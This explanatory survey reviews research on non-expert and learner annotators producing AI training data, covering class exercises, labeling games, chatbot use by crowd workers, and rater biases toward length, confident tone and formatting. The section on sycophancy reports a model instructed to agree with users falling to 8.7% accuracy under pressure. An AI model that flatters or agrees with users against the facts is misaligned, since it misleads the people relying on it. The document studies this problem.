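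In other cases the learners shared a real misunderstanding. A Korean film review called the story difficult and the film worth watching, with no period between the two short remarks. The learners took the review as negative, while the native speakers correctly took it as positive. An Indonesian question contained a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" but in practice means "religion". All the native speakers found the answer and none of the learners did.

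More learners at the same stage would probably not have corrected these two labels, which every learner got wrong. Such items were rare, with between zero and three per task and none in the names task. These counts understate how many errors the learners shared, because a label can still be wrong after voting when only four of six learners make the same mistake.

Some of the learners' test scores also rose as they worked. In each session, Yoo and colleagues tested the learners before and after labeling on ten words from that session's texts. Beginners improved from 7.3 to 8.4, while advanced learners, who already knew nearly all the words, improved from 9.3 to 9.4. Scores on questions from official language exams did not change significantly within a session, but scores before labeling were about 4 percentage points higher in the last session than in the first.

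No group took the tests without also doing the labeling, so practice with the test itself may explain part of the gain. If labeling does teach vocabulary, it helps beginners most, and their labels had the most room for improvement.

### The limit of the training test

Yoo and colleagues also trained language models on simulated learner labels, and these models reached about 94% of the performance of models trained on the original labels. For English sentiment, the simulated learner labels gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for simulated native-speaker labels and 89.6% for the original labels.

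Yoo and colleagues simulated the labels because the learners had produced too few real ones to train a model. For each correct label, they calculated how often the learners' majority had chosen each possible answer. They then relabeled 10,000 items from existing datasets at those rates. If the learners' majority had called 10% of positive reviews negative, for example, the simulation would mark about 10% of the positive reviews in the training data as negative, regardless of what the reviews said.

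Real mistakes are more common on some kinds of reviews than on others. If the learners' mistakes came mostly from slang, most of the wrong labels would be on reviews with slang, and a model could learn to treat slang as a sign of a bad review. In the simulation, reviews with slang were no more likely than others to be mislabeled, so the model had no such pattern to learn.

The simulation kept any overall bias toward one answer, but it turned mistakes about particular kinds of item into random errors. So the result shows that a model can tolerate random errors at about the rate that learners make mistakes. It doesn't show whether the learners' misconceptions would carry over to the model. Testing that would require training a model on the learners' actual answers, then evaluating it on the kinds of sentence they misread.

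### Students who label feelings and interviews

Kasumba and Neumann, in *Practical Sentiment Analysis for Education*, trained a program on real labels from students in a laboratory session of an introductory data science course at Washington University in St. Louis. The students read 1,285 comments that other students had written about their homework and rated the feeling in each from very negative to very positive. Each comment received five or six ratings on average. Kasumba and Neumann reduced these ratings to negative, neutral or positive and combined them, giving more weight to the more reliable students.

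Three experts had supplied reference labels for one of the two sets of comments. Kasumba and Neumann measured agreement with these labels by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The students' combined labels scored 0.61. The writers' own ratings of their homework experience scored only 0.53, partly because some writers gave a good rating and then described a bad experience.

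The better of two kinds of classifier found 74% of the negative comments when trained on the experts' labels, 67% when trained on the students' labels, and 51% when trained on the writers' own ratings. The students' labels, which came from a class exercise, therefore provided most of the improvement over the writers' ratings that the experts' labels did. The students were new to data science, but recognizing another student's frustration with an assignment required little knowledge of the subject.

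The exercise's grading could have hidden shared mistakes, because students earned quiz credit for ratings within one point of the median of everyone else's. This rule discourages careless clicking, but it also rewards students for guessing what their classmates will say. Kasumba and Neumann reduced the scale to three categories partly because they noticed that the rule might make students avoid extreme ratings.

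Reading interviews for research is harder, because the student has to know what counts as relevant. In *Annota*, Palea, Vadhul and Lee studied a business strategy class of 122 students, most of whom had never done this work. The students were asked to mark the sentences in interviews that bore on a research question about a local non-profit organization, such as its strengths and weaknesses. Two of the researchers prepared the reference labels and classed some sentences as so clearly relevant that every student should have marked them. On average, only 34% of the students marked each of these sentences.

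Majority voting did not work here. About 40 students answered each question, so a sentence marked by 34% of them would get only about 14 votes and be rejected. In three cases the vote selected none of the required sentences.

Palea and colleagues scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts relevant and irrelevant sentences equally. On the two research questions they checked, the average student scored 0.68 and 0.60, while the majority vote scored lower, at 0.63 and 0.49. Dawid–Skene weighting raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.72, about as good as the best student in the class. About 15 students were enough to get most of this improvement.

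The weighting worked because the students' main error was missing relevant sentences. If a typical irrelevant sentence gets two marks (an invented figure), then 14 marks are strong evidence that a sentence is relevant, even if most of the class didn't mark it. Different students miss different sentences, so a large class together finds most of the relevant ones.

In later interviews, two students said they had misunderstood the question, confusing the organization's internal weaknesses with threats from outside. One of them had counted the COVID pandemic as a weakness. The weighting could not have corrected this misunderstanding if most of the class had shared it.

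### Students who explain programming mistakes

Explaining what is wrong with a program takes more knowledge than labeling a comment, and the explanation can also serve as a demonstration. Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, collected 1,920 such explanations in a first programming course at the University of Auckland. Over 700 students, most with little or no earlier experience, each looked at three faulty C programs. One program was supposed to add up the positive numbers in a list but added their positions instead.

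Each student first tried to find an input that would make the program fail, and to state both the wrong output and the right one. The success rate was 68% on the easiest of the three problems and about 42% on each of the others. Everyone then saw a corrected version of the program and wrote an explanation as if tutoring a classmate.

An expert checked 300 of the explanations and judged 77.3% of them correct. The figure was 84.3% for students who had found a failing input and 68.0% for those who had not. The students could see the corrected program, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for students working without help. Even with that help, nearly a third of the students who had not found a failing input explained the fault wrongly.

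Pădurean and colleagues then trained two small language models, Llama 3 and Phi-3, on nearly all the explanations, including the wrong ones. The trained models correctly explained 86.7% and 88.3% of the faults, more than the students did. Before training, the same models, given a simple instruction, correctly explained only 56.7% and 55.0%.

This result is less surprising because the models were tested on the same 30 faulty programs that the students had explained, and the training data contained about 63 student explanations of each. When most explanations of a fault are correct, a model that learns the most common one will usually be correct too. The test did not measure how well the models would explain a fault that no student had discussed.

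Shorter answers probably also account for part of the improvement. The untrained models wrote more than 200 words on average, which allowed more chances for a false statement, while the trained ones wrote 48 and 68. A carefully written instruction to keep the answer short raised the untrained models to 71.7% and 80.0% without any student data. With 30 programs, each counts for 3.3 percentage points, so Phi-3's further gain from training amounts to two or three programs.

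Pădurean and colleagues saw no sign that the models had picked up misconceptions from the students, but they recommend watching for this in future. They scored each explanation as right or wrong and did not report whether the wrong ones agreed with each other. Their figures therefore don't show whether the students who were wrong shared a false belief or were confused in different ways.

### Judging and writing for classmates

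Teachers have long asked students to grade one another, so students' judgments can be compared with an expert's on the same work. *Student Peer Assessment in Higher Education* (Falchikov and Goldfinch, 2000) combined 48 studies that compared students' marks with teachers' marks. The average correlation was 0.69, so students put their classmates' work in roughly the same order as their teachers did, but there was plenty of disagreement about individual pieces. Students agreed more closely with teachers when they gave one overall judgment based on criteria they understood well than when they marked several aspects separately.

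As with the headline ratings, the correlation does not show whether the students as a group marked too generously. Such generosity matters a great deal if a project uses the marks to decide which answers are good enough to train on. It matters less for preference comparisons, because a judge who is equally generous to both answers still picks the better one.

Falchikov and Goldfinch also found that marks from several students agreed with the teachers' marks no better than marks from a single student. This could mean that classmates largely make the same errors. But the finding comes from comparing studies with different courses and tasks, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds more graders to the same essays.

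Some courses go further and ask students to write the material. Learnersourcing collects useful material from students' coursework, such as exercises, explanations or ratings, in a way that should also help the students learn. According to *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (Khosravi, Denny and colleagues, 2023), doubts about quality have partly held it back, and experts cannot review everything students produce.

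Pirttinen, Denny and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned From Four Computing Education Crowdsourcing Systems*, report that 900,000 students have used PeerWise, a website where students write multiple-choice questions for one another, and that it holds more than 6.5 million of them. They conclude from their own systems that students can produce good learning material. They also warn that students rate classmates' work differently when people can be identified, with biases involving gender and nationality.

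PeerWise publishes each question immediately, without checking it. Students who answer can compare their answer with the author's suggested answer and with other students' answers. This can expose a slip by the author, but not a misconception the author shares with most of the class.

CodeWrite, a similar website for programming exercises, checks solutions by running them instead of relying on opinion. The author must supply a solution and examples of the correct output, and the website tests whether the solution produces them. Many beginners expect 7 divided by 2 to give 3.5 in C, but with whole numbers it gives 3. A student with this belief would see the test fail. The check cannot help a student who has misread the exercise, since the solution and the examples would contain the same mistake.

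### When most of the class believes the same wrong thing

Physics has no such automatic check on an explanation, and its beginners share some well-known false beliefs. If you throw a ball straight up, the only forces on it after it leaves your hand are gravity and a little air resistance. Many students believe that the hand also gives the ball an upward force, which gradually runs out. The belief fits everyday experience, where things stop moving unless somebody keeps pushing them.

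If such students compared two AI answers, one that mentions only gravity and one that describes the fading upward force, many would probably choose the second and find it clearer. They would make the same choice on questions about arrows, footballs and rockets with their engines off, so their ratings would consistently train the reward model to favor a false explanation of motion.

Taking a course does not reliably remove the belief. Physics teachers measure progress with the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers match common misconceptions. In *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods*, Hake (1998) collected scores from before and after 62 introductory courses with about 6,500 students in total, mostly on this test or an earlier version.

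In the 14 traditionally taught courses, students gained an average of 23% of the marks they had missed at the start. In the 48 courses built around discussion and hands-on activities, they gained 48%. A student who has just finished introductory mechanics may therefore calculate well and still give the common wrong answer about the ball.

Such tests could also help with data collection, because teachers have already identified questions that mislead most beginners. A project could use those questions as check items instead of relying on a random selection to include one.

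### Which tasks suit learners, and at what stage

Learners are most reliable on tasks that mainly require skills they already have. Students can recognize a classmate's frustration, and language learners can find names in a text even at a basic level. Learners are also useful for searching long documents, if the project combines their work in a way that allows for omissions. They are least reliable when the right answer conflicts with a belief that seems obvious to beginners, or depends on an expression that nobody at their level has seen.

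For language work, the evidence favors using learners who have reached at least the intermediate stage. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment, excluding beginners raised the learners' average only from 7.48 to 7.66, but most of the gain was on sentiment and comprehension, where beginners were weakest. Advanced learners did no better overall than intermediate ones, so a project would gain little by accepting only advanced learners.

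In other subjects, the level of a course is a poor guide to how accurately its students grade. Falchikov and Goldfinch found no sign that students on advanced courses graded more like their teachers than beginners did, perhaps because the work they graded was also more advanced. Testing whether a student understands the particular item is more informative. If Pădurean and colleagues had kept only the explanations from students who first made the program fail, they would have lost 43% of their sample and raised its accuracy from 77% to 84%.

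## Do games and prizes produce good training data?

Before Luis von Ahn co-founded Duolingo, he built a game that collected data from people playing for fun. He and Laura Dabbish, both at Carnegie Mellon University, put the ESP Game online in August 2003. They wanted to label images so that search engines could find them and screen readers could describe them to blind people. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* reports that 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels for 293,760 images over the next four months. Thirty-three of them each played more than 1,000 games, which took over 50 hours.

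The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They cannot communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, then they score points and move on to the next picture. A pair has two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures. The instructions ask players to guess what their partner is typing, not to describe the picture. Because the picture is the only thing the two players have in common, a word they both type probably describes it, and the game stores that word as a label.

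A player who types nonsense scores only if the partner types the same nonsense. A large group could arrange this in advance, for example by agreeing online to type "a" for every picture. A sudden drop in the average time to a match would reveal the scheme, and the game could then pair players with recordings of earlier games, where typing "a" would not produce a match.

Taboo words force players to vary their answers. Once a pair has agreed on "dog", the next pair to see that picture cannot use the word and may agree on "leash" instead. That word then becomes taboo too, and a picture can have up to six. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had never played the game to judge the first six labels for each of 20 images. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they judged only 1.7% of the labels to have nothing to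 do with the image.

Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

### Why agreement favors the obvious answer

A player who recognizes an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green" (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, *Rethinking the ESP Game*, 2009). In data from Google's version of the game, colors made up more than 10% of the taboo words, and 81% of the images labeled "guy" were also labeled "man".

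Robertson and colleagues then wrote a program that played with human partners without looking at the pictures, guessing only from the taboo words. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". The program found a match on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without taboo words, so the taboo words, which were meant to produce variety, also made labels easier to guess. The labels were still true, since a person who could see the picture had typed them too, but many were so predictable that they added little information.

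Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, showed mathematically why players behave this way. In their model, each player first decides how much effort to make. A player who makes little effort thinks of only the most common words that fit the picture, while one who makes more effort draws on all the words that fit. Each player then chooses what order to type the words in. If both players want to match as early as possible, neither can do better than to make little effort and start with the most common word. Making little effort is the best choice even when the partner makes more.

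Better scoring could change this. Jain and Parkes found that if players care most about matching on rare words, starting with the rarest word becomes a stable strategy and, under some further conditions, so does thinking hard. However, the designer has to know which words are rare for each picture, so Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some of the points later, after more people have played. Google gave between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but the difference was too small to matter much. When Robertson's team had the program aim for points instead of matches, its first guess was the same 95% of the time.

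The obvious answer is normally true for pictures of dogs and trees, but agreement is a worse test when the obvious answer is a shared misconception. Suppose players see a chimpanzee and can type only one word each, and 60% would type "monkey" while 10% would type the correct "ape" (invented figures). Two random players would then agree on "monkey" 36% of the time and on "ape" 1% of the time. A player who knows that chimpanzees are apes would still score six times as often by typing "monkey". Taboo words do not correct the mistake, because they make later pairs add new labels but don't let them remove old ones. The students who earned quiz credit for staying close to their classmates' median rating had a similar incentive to match the common answer.

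### A contest to read lung scans

A game can reduce this problem by scoring players against reference labels instead of against each other. DiagnosUs, a phone app from the company Centaur Labs, runs contests of this kind, in which users label medical images for small cash prizes. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used it to label 2,384 six-second ultrasound clips from 203 emergency patients. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that run down from the surface of the lung and indicate congestion. They had to decide whether each clip showed no B-lines, discrete (separate) B-lines, or confluent B-lines, which are thicker bands. The contest worked as follows:

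1. Six experts labeled 393 of the clips, and their majority answer became the reference label. The contest used 195 of these clips to train users and kept the other 198 as a test.
2. Anyone with an iPhone could join. If a clip already had a label, the app showed it after the user answered. Otherwise, it only thanked the user. Users never saw the right answers to the test clips.
3. The app tracked each user's accuracy on the last 50 clips with feedback. It counted an opinion only if that accuracy was at least 80% at the time, and only after the user had answered 25 such clips.
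4. A new clip received a label once the leading answer was three votes ahead, or after 15 opinions. The app then used that clip for feedback and scoring too.

In 138 hours, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions. The app counted 34,363 of them, from 114 users. The majority vote among the counted opinions matched the reference label on 87.9% of the test clips. The average expert matched it on 85.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

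This comparison favored the experts, because each expert's own vote helped set the reference label. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4% against the same labels. The difference was too large to be due to chance.

Many people in the crowd were not complete novices. About 45% of all users reported medical experience, and they gave 64.7% of the counted opinions. The rest had learned from clips that experts had labeled. Individual users improved with practice and reached about 80% after seeing roughly 75 test clips.

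### Accuracy on normal and abnormal scans

The overall figure depends heavily on the normal clips, which made up 70% of the test. A person who answered "no B-lines" every time would have scored 70% without looking. The results for each class were very different:

| Reference label | Test clips | Crowd's majority | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
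| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The crowd did better than the experts on normal lungs but labeled only 50% of the clips with discrete B-lines correctly, compared with 63.9% for the experts. There were only 36 of those clips, so the gap could be chance. If the three classes counted equally, the crowd would score 76.1% and the average expert 78.2%. When labels are compared with the majority of the other five experts, the crowd scores higher, at 76.9% to the experts' 71.2%. The crowd was therefore about as good as a single expert overall, but a model trained on its labels would get its least reliable examples in the class that is hardest to recognize.

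More votes would hardly have improved accuracy. The average test clip had 41 counted opinions, and using only seven per clip gave almost the same accuracy as using all of them. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore ones that many of the better users shared.

Some of these may not have been mistakes. The six experts all agreed on only 52.5% of the test clips. Agreement among the experts was 60% on clips where the crowd's answer differed from the reference label, compared with 89% on the other clips. Expert opinion was the best standard available, because doctors have no other established way to confirm B-lines.

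The scoring rule could also have reinforced a shared mistake. By the end of the contest, 1,991 clips had crowd labels, and only 195 of the clips used for feedback had expert labels. If the early high scorers all misread a certain kind of clip, the app would have taught later users the same mistake and marked down anyone who disagreed. The expert labels reduced this risk but didn't remove it.

Duggan and colleagues credit the game format with motivating users, but they did not run the same task without prizes or competition. The feedback and the 80% rule might have worked equally well with ordinary paid annotators. They also left for future research whether a model trained on the crowd's labels would do as well as one trained on experts' labels. Three of the researchers had a financial interest in the outcome. An earlier version of the paper, *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to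 Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2023), lists them as the chief executive, an employee and a former employee of Centaur Labs, all with shares in the company.

### Comparing pictures for game money

Some games reward players for watching advertisements. In *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) replaced some of these advertisements with preference comparisons in Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game for phones. Players read a short description, saw two AI-generated images and chose the one that matched it better. They received in-game currency according to their accuracy.

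Most of these choices had no definite right answer, so Zhou mixed in check items where one of the two images came from an entirely different description. Players who did badly on these lost access to the task and went back to watching advertisements. New players saw only check items, and those who did well gradually saw fewer of them.

In three weeks, 188 players judged about 16,000 pairs, including about 6,000 check items. Zhou estimates that the game lost only about $8 in advertising revenue. Sixteen players did nearly half the work, and one of them labeled more than 2,000 pairs. A dataset like this can therefore reflect the taste of far fewer people than took part.

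The average player was right on 74% of the check items. Because the weaker players soon had to leave, the average label came from a player with 83% accuracy. This is not very high for a choice between a relevant image and an unrelated one, where guessing gives 50%. If every mistake came from a random guess, a player with 83% accuracy was guessing on about a third of the pairs. Zhou suspects that many players did not read the descriptions properly and suggests a timer to stop them from answering too quickly. An early version let players call a pair a tie, but Zhou removed the option because some players chose it even when one image was clearly better.

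Repeated labels could average out hasty guesses, but only about 1,100 of the roughly 6,800 pairs in the final dataset had more than one label. Players also struggled with descriptions that mentioned obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar art styles. A check item with an unrelated image would rarely reveal this weakness, since a player can often reject the image without knowing the name.

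Zhou then trained an image generator, Flux Schnell, on the images that players had preferred. The trained version followed descriptions more closely, though Zhou supports this only with example images. Image quality fell. Zhou attributes the drop to training the generator on its own output, because doing so without the players' choices caused a similar drop.

### Looking for questions that a model gets wrong

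Players can also help by finding a model's weak points. Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, call their method gamified adversarial prompting. More than 50,000 people joined their game on the messaging app Telegram within a few weeks. A player sees a picture and asks an AI model questions about it, trying to find one it answers incorrectly. The player marks each reply correct or wrong. A session has ten pictures, with up to two minutes for each.

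To check whether players judged the replies honestly, Yadav and colleagues made five of the ten pictures simple enough for the model to describe without error. For these, the game sometimes told the model to include a small mistake in its answer, and players earned 20 points for each planted mistake they caught. They earned nothing on the five harder pictures, but they didn't know which pictures were which.

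The simple pictures also show how far to trust a click on "wrong". Let *w* be the share of answers with a planted mistake, *f* the share of those that players mark wrong, and *g* the share of correct answers that they mark wrong. Then

P(answer is wrong | player marks it wrong) = f · w / (f · w + g · (1 − w))

Suppose that half the answers contain a planted mistake and players catch 90% of them. A click on "wrong" is then right 90% of the time if players also reject 10% of the correct answers, but only 75% of the time if they reject 30%. Yadav and colleagues kept a question only when clicks on "wrong" were right more than 80% of the time.

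A player who wanted points quickly could mark every answer as wrong. With planted mistakes in half the answers, this would earn about half the available points with almost no thought. The formula gives 50% for that player alone, so the filter would throw out the questions.

One weakness of the filter is that it assumes a click on "wrong" is as trustworthy on a hard picture as on a simple one. A player who never misjudges a photograph of two objects may well miscount the people in a crowded street. Players could also learn to recognize the simple pictures and stop trying on the others, where they could not earn points. Yadav and colleagues checked samples by hand and report that this did not happen.

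The only player material in the final dataset was 3,683 questions, 2,683 for training and 1,000 for testing. Trained in-house staff wrote the correct answers, and a language model revised them. So a player's false belief could lead to an unnecessary question but would not directly teach the model a false answer.

GPT-4 graded the models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. MiniCPM, the small model that players had questioned, scored 0.147 on the test questions before training. Yadav and colleagues give its score after training as 0.477 in one place and 0.447 in another. The much larger GPT-4V scored 0.637 without this training. The test consisted of questions chosen because MiniCPM had failed to answer them, which partly explains its low starting score. On ten other tests, its scores rose on six and fell on four, mostly by small amounts, and the largest relative change was a drop from 87.9 to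 82.2. The training clearly helped MiniCPM with the kind of question that players asked, but improved it little in general.

### Do rewards spoil the work?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that AI developers rely too much on payment. They accept that higher pay often leads to more effort, but say that payment gradually replaces people's own interest in a task. As that interest fades, companies have to pay more and supervise more closely, and workers concentrate on finishing quickly. Splitting work into tasks of a few seconds makes this worse, because workers no longer see what the work is for.

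Santy and colleagues' main evidence from psychology is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some received one as a surprise and some got nothing. Those who had expected a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and judges rated their pictures slightly lower. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write a lot of useful material without pay.

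The experiment applies best to people who would have done the work anyway, and less to people who would never look at an ultrasound scan without a contest. The contest also paid for accuracy, while many crowd work platforms pay for each completed task, which encourages speed. DiagnosUs users matched the average expert overall, even with cash prizes.

Enjoyment may keep people playing a game, but the scoring rule determines which answers they give. Santy and colleagues consider games a promising alternative because people play them by choice. The ESP Game's players also chose to play, and they still entered whichever labels would match fastest. A designer who wants careful labels has to make careful labeling the best way to win, whether the prize is money or points.

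The disagreement is partly about what makes data good. Santy and colleagues define quality by naturalness, meaning how people behave when nobody has set them an artificial task. This is a sensible standard for conversations or personal preferences. For a medical scan, it matters more that the label is correct than that it was produced naturally.

They also acknowledge that games are hard to use for this purpose, because machine learning researchers seldom know how to design an enjoyable game and a game may attract some groups of people much more than others. They know of no game that has supplied machine learning data over a long period. Projects in other sciences have lasted longer, such as Foldit, in which players work on the structure of proteins.

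### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can now save time by passing the work to a chatbot. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on two platforms about drones and privacy, and checked the written answers for signs of chatbot use, mainly copying and pasting (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). The rate of suspected chatbot use was under 10% on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a chatbot, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants.

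Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behavior more directly. They persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories, and matched these with records of 712,930 tasks the workers had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, it contributed to only 1% of the submissions. The rate did not rise over that period.

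The two results for Prolific are compatible. Xu and Malkin's survey included open questions, where it is tempting to paste in text, while Sehgal and colleagues counted tasks of every kind. Sehgal and colleagues' figure could also be too low, because about three quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. Neither study measured the rate among people who label data for AI companies.

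In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 people who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 38 of whom had done so to train machine learning models. Forty-four had noticed answers that seemed to come from a chatbot, and six of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

On a factual question, a chatbot may give a better answer than the annotator, so using one does not always make the label less accurate. The damage is clearer when a developer wants to know what people themselves think. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% included a personal answer such as an attitude or a preference. A reward model trained on such answers would partly learn a chatbot's preferences instead of human ones.

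Chatbot use can also defeat majority voting, because people who ask the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that seven workers label each item and each decides independently whether to use a chatbot. If 1% of workers use one, fewer than one group in a million will have a majority of chatbot answers, compared with 97% of groups if 80% of workers do. Seven matching labels might then provide little more evidence than a single chatbot answer.

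The usual safeguards work poorly against chatbot use. Check items catch people who click at random, but a chatbot can answer many of the items correctly. Prolific's detector covers only open questions, while more than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers. Asking people not to use AI may help on some platforms, since Xu and Malkin found no sign of chatbot use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality got worse.

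Workers also risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI. Because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, the team recommends that platforms look at each worker's record across many tasks. Excluding the 21 heaviest users would have reduced the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if a platform could have identified them in advance.

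## What systematic errors do non-experts make when they rate AI answers?

A novice who cannot check the facts in a chatbot's answer can still see how long it is, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with them and how neatly it is laid out. Each of these features can sway many raters in the same direction. The resulting systematic errors are hard to measure because good answers are often longer and better laid out than bad ones. The most informative experiments change one feature and keep the rest of the answer as similar as possible.

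### Longer answers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how length affects practicing lawyers' choices between documents. They had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked the lawyers to choose the better of two. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the better document was also the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers later repeated 300 of their comparisons after the model had made the weaker document longer than the better one. They chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

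A simple model separates the two influences. Let *Q* be the advantage that the better document gets from everything except length, and *L* the advantage of being longer. Then

share before = 50% + *Q* + *L*, and share after = 50% + *Q* − *L*

This gives 7.0 percentage points for *Q* and 13.3 for *L*, so about two thirds of the better document's original lead over chance was associated with length. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 94%. Some of that share may be justified, since a longer legal document can contain more useful analysis. Even so, a reward model fitted to the repeated comparisons would score the weaker document about 0.25 points higher.

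Public votes show a smaller effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better reply. Replies that were longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after controlling for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote the reply. In an otherwise even match, this raises the longer reply's chance from 50% to 52%. Length mattered much more among short replies (44.6% higher odds) than among long ones (6.3%), which is consistent with people wanting a complete answer but caring little about extra length.

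The preference for longer answers also varies between languages and datasets. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test collection, people judging relevance favored longer answers most often in Hindi, 85.6% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its preference data as consistent but modest.

Developers cannot safely remove the influence of length altogether. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of doing so more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favored the longer answer.

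### Confident tone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the basic experiment on tone, using models that are now old. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, they showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. In one part of the study, they varied whether the model claimed to be sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answer. People's confidence in the answer rose with each step up in the model's claimed certainty. Longer explanations also raised it, although the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

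In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read the models' normal wording gave a right answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the wording did not convey. In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better.

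Tone is still a poor guide to accuracy in more recent work. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge (wording that admits doubt). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. A rater who marks down hedged answers will therefore catch some errors but miss most of them.

Hedges in the right places make people more careful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong messages in their original wording, but only 34% when researchers, who knew which messages were wrong, added a hedge to each one. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges were in correct messages, and acceptance did not change significantly.

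These experiments measured what people believed or accepted, not which answer they would prefer in a comparison. A novice who wants a correct answer will presumably choose the one that sounds more credible, but the effect on preferences could be larger or smaller than the measured effect.

### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to agree mildly with the user, and one to agree strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

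The researchers first tested the four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the standard version with 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version with 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accurate version's average rating for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. Its average rating for satisfaction was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the standard version.

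These people never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly prefer false answers. The instructions probably also changed how warm each version sounded, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. People did not rate the more agreeable version significantly higher than the standard one. This may be partly because the standard version was already agreeable. In one test with two possible answers, it chose the one matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time.

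*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Both differences appeared whether people read a hypothetical exchange or chatted with the model themselves.

On a policy question, agreeing with the user may be harmless. On a factual question it is harmful whenever the user is wrong.

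### Formatting and polish

In the Compar:IA votes, bold text was more clearly associated with winning than any other kind of formatting. After Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and the other features they measured, replies with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning. Replies with one standard deviation more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. In an even match, these increases would raise a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

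Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked at least two. People who have longer conversations may read answers more carefully, or they may ask different kinds of questions.

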